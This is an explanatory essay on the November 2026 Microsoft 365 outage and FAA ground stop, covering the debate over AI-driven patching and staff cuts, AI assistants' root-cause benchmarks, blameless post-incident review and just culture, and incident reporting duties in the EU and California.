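Engineers spent about a third of the Microsoft 365 outage diagnosing the problem and the rest building and installing the repair. In iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna explained that the normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change several months old. Engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code. Waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed the servers they brought back, so they worked on large blocks of servers at once, in some cases more than half a region.

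In July, by contrast, Microsoft ended another disruption by reversing a recent network change, according to the University of Toronto's *Microsoft 365 Service Degradation (North America)* (2026). An organisation that relies on rollback should find out how far back it can go, and practise doing it. In the 2020 login failure, the automatic rollback broke down, and Microsoft afterwards increased its rollback drills.

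The failure led some hospitals in Britain to cancel operations and some staff to use paper records, IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported. Tools that connect ChatGPT and Claude to Microsoft email also returned errors, although the models were working. Microsoft's later report found that no business email was permanently lost.

Microsoft's explanation changed as the company learned more. On the second day it blamed a problem during an earlier "network capacity upgrade", Nickelsburg reports in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*. Three days later Lamanna described the July fix. First explanations are often incomplete, so it helps to label them as provisional.

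### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures in the country. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary account on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router, a device that directs network traffic, at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He returned on 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that, according to Bedford, the main fibre line had a fault the technician did not know about. The technician eventually forced the installation through, which flooded the network with signals through a backup copper line.

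The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network stabilised after responders blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Texas. The FAA also switched off one function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution. Aircraft already in the air landed safely.

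The FAA restored service the same day by finding where the bad signals came from and cutting those places off, more than two weeks before it could give Congress a probable cause. Microsoft's barriers between groups of servers had failed, so its engineers had to understand the bug before they could stop it.

Officials have found no link between either outage and an AI fault. IBTimes UK reported in *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) that Microsoft ruled out AI agents, and that Bedford told reporters on 14 November there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

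### Hurried repairs and missing experts

Failures at Apple, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed within days, and people looked for a common explanation. One possible explanation is that AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that organisations have to install many more patches, any of which can break something. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said companies were patching flaws on a much larger scale than before. Senator Mark Warner made a similar argument.

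Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in one monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. The argument makes sense in general, because if one repair in 10,000 caused a serious outage, the chance of at least one would rise from 1.7% with 170 repairs to 13% with 1,400.

The rush to patch security flaws does not explain the two best-documented outages well. Microsoft spent weeks releasing its July change, a fix for an earlier problem, and its accounts do not describe it as a rushed security patch. The FAA's contractor was replacing equipment on an ageing copper line that was due to be discontinued. The explanation fits the NSA case better, because TechRadar's *Plan for more disruption, not less* (2026) lists maintenance and security patches as the stated cause. But Singh's *US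 tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that the former official Anne Neuberger said only that she suspected patching. Delaying patches is also risky, since attackers can use the same AI tools to find the flaws.

The other argument is about staff cuts. Kalle Lyytinen, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, told AFP that companies are cutting the people who maintain their systems, and that fewer and fewer people understand what AI-written code is doing (Kitson, 2026, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*). The engineering blog Rands in Repose says layoffs certainly removed people who knew how things worked and had never written it down. It also offers a more ordinary explanation, that companies make many complicated changes in the weeks before the Black Friday sales.

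This argument has less evidence behind it. Microsoft's engineers needed eight hours to find what was blocking connections. One would expect that delay if the right people had left, but also if a capable team were looking for a three-month-old bug. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to compare diagnosis times before and after the cuts, in teams that lost experienced people and teams that did not. Amazon's engineers made a related complaint earlier in the year, but it was more about workload than lost knowledge. It is plausible that staff cuts slow recovery, but so far there is little evidence that they explain what failed in November.

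### AI assistants during an incident

Companies increasingly ask AI to find the cause of a failure, and two benchmarks from 2025 measured how well it could do this. In *OpenRCA*, Junjielong Xu and colleagues gave models the records of 335 failures in business software, and the best model identified the full cause in 11.34% of them. In *ITBench*, Saurabh Jha and colleagues found that agents resolved 13.8% of simulated incidents. Both tests used models that are now out of date, and current ones can do much longer software tasks, so these scores are weak evidence of what an assistant could do today. The tests also left out the people who would have to act on the answer.

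How much an assistant helps depends on how quickly people can check its suggestions. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves 30 minutes, a wrong one that the team follows wastes 40, and the assistant is right 70% of the time. It then saves an average of nine minutes per incident. If the team first spends five minutes on a test that exposes every wrong diagnosis, the saving rises to 16 minutes. With the test, the assistant would be worth using even if it were right only one time in five. Teams should ask it for a quick test that would show whether its diagnosis is wrong, and for the log entries it based the diagnosis on.

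AI also affects the number of incidents because people use it to write software. Google's DORA research programme (unrelated to the EU act with the same initials) surveyed technology workers in June and July 2025. According to results quoted by RedMonk (2025), people who used AI more reported higher personal effectiveness and better organisational performance, but also less stable software releases. Greater AI use was also linked to more work delivered, reversing the previous year's result. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised to see speed improve before stability.

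These findings are self-reported and come from one point in time. Teams under pressure may adopt AI faster and release less carefully, which would produce the same pattern without AI causing it. Unstable releases are also much more common than major outages. Still, such a survey is reason enough to track failed changes as a team adopts AI, and to expect some extra repair work. In Google's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-written code, so many developers already see a need to check it.

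Responders may also lose their understanding of the system. If an assistant resolves nine incidents in ten, an engineer who used to handle 50 a year now handles only the five hardest, which is another example of Bainbridge's irony. The closest evidence is the programming experiment described earlier, in which people who had used an AI assistant were worse at finding errors in code. As with radiologists, it helps if engineers write down their own theory before reading the AI's and handle some minor incidents without the AI. At the review, the engineer should be able to explain the repair to a colleague without the AI's help.

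### Blameless review and just culture

After an incident, someone has to find out what people knew and why they acted as they did. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, described reviews in which engineers could give a detailed account of their mistakes without fear of punishment. In a blameless review, reviewers ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. The answer is often something the organisation can change, such as a confusing screen or a warning that is usually false.

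One objection to this approach is that an organisation can use it to escape responsibility. If a failure has no culprit, perhaps no one has to resign, pay or apologise. Bedford told Congress that the state of air traffic systems was "all of our fault" and urged members to fix the problem, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). That may fairly describe 25 years of neglect, but it also suits an agency that failed to supervise its contractor and wants more money. The next day his superior, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, called the outage "our vendor's error".

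A just culture is one reply to this objection. EU aviation law defines it as a culture that does not punish people for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In his version, the engineer and lawyer David Marx recommends consoling someone who made a slip, coaching someone who took a risk without recognising it, and punishing someone who knowingly disregarded a serious danger. A common test is to ask whether another person with the same training would have done the same.

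The technician in Arkansas did not know about the fault in the line when he forced through an installation that had already failed once. Duffy said that L3Harris technicians there were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reported that the department had allowed the work on a busy Friday afternoon because it expected little or no effect on air traffic. Forcing the installation looks risky, but another technician might well have done the same. It would be unfair to judge him without hearing from him, and The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reported that the FAA had not been able to interview him.

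Just culture doesn't specify who draws the line between taking a risk and being reckless. In *Just Culture* (2007), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued that who draws the line matters more than exactly where it is. Managers who judge their own staff have a stake in the result, and people judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. It is better for someone outside the chain of command to decide, in an inquiry kept separate from the incident review.

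Protecting individuals also does not require protecting their organisation. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris and to audit the FAA's supervision of it, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. He also complained that he could not get the network logs because the contractor owned them, but L3Harris said that FAA officials had been reading them since 14 November. An organisation that buys AI can avoid this kind of dispute with a contract that gives it access to the logs and to the people involved.

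### Actions that someone can check

A review is of little use unless something changes afterwards. Bedford promised "better surveillance on our contractor", but no one could tell on a given day whether the FAA had done it. An action needs an owner, a date and a test that could fail, so that people can check whether it was done. The examples here are invented.

| Vague promise | Owner | Date | Test |
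|---|---|---|---|
| Test on more realistic machines | Head of load testing | 15 January | The newest servers handle the traffic of 12 November with a fifth of them switched off |
| Supervise contractors better | Network manager | 1 February | An unannounced check of ten installations finds that every crew tested the line first |
| Remind staff to watch for AI errors | Head of radiology | 1 March | In a rehearsal, staff notice within five minutes that the flags have stopped |

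Microsoft plans design changes, including smaller failure zones and a different way of redistributing traffic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). These changes would address how the failure spread, which matters more than removing one bug. Customers can judge them better if the company also publishes test results.

Research is mixed on whether reviews prevent repeat incidents. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues examined 302 reviews from eight years at one US academic hospital. The most common remedies were training, process changes and policy reminders, and several kinds of accident happened again despite repeated reviews. The results were more encouraging in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), where Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined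 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average.

The two results are compatible. Debriefs help people do a task better when they will soon do it again, but a rare hospital accident involves different staff each time, and they may never see the report. Rare events also make success hard to measure. If a serious outage happens once in four years on average, there is a 61% chance of going two years without one even if nothing has improved. It is more practical to count completed actions, repeat the tests and watch for smaller failures of the same kind.

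With AI, the system may also change before the review is finished. Vanessa Huerta Granda, who manages resilience engineering at the lender Enova, raised this problem in her QCon San Francisco talk *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026). A lesson about one model's behaviour can be out of date within weeks, so the remedy will last longer if it is written as a test that every future version has to pass before release.

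### Incidents that companies must report

Organisations must report some incidents to the authorities long before they finish reviewing them. These are the main reporting duties in the EU and California in December 2026.

| Who must report | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for those that signed the EU's code of practice |
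| EU: financial firms | Major technology incidents, including those that involve AI | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it |
| California: developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

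Article 73 of the AI Act sets a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems, with a general deadline of 15 days and shorter deadlines for deaths and disruption to critical infrastructure. It will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules start to apply, from December 2027. Robotaxi companies have separate duties to report collisions. Most chatbot outages and drops in answer quality fall outside all of these rules unless they injure someone, disrupt critical infrastructure or cause a major incident at a bank.
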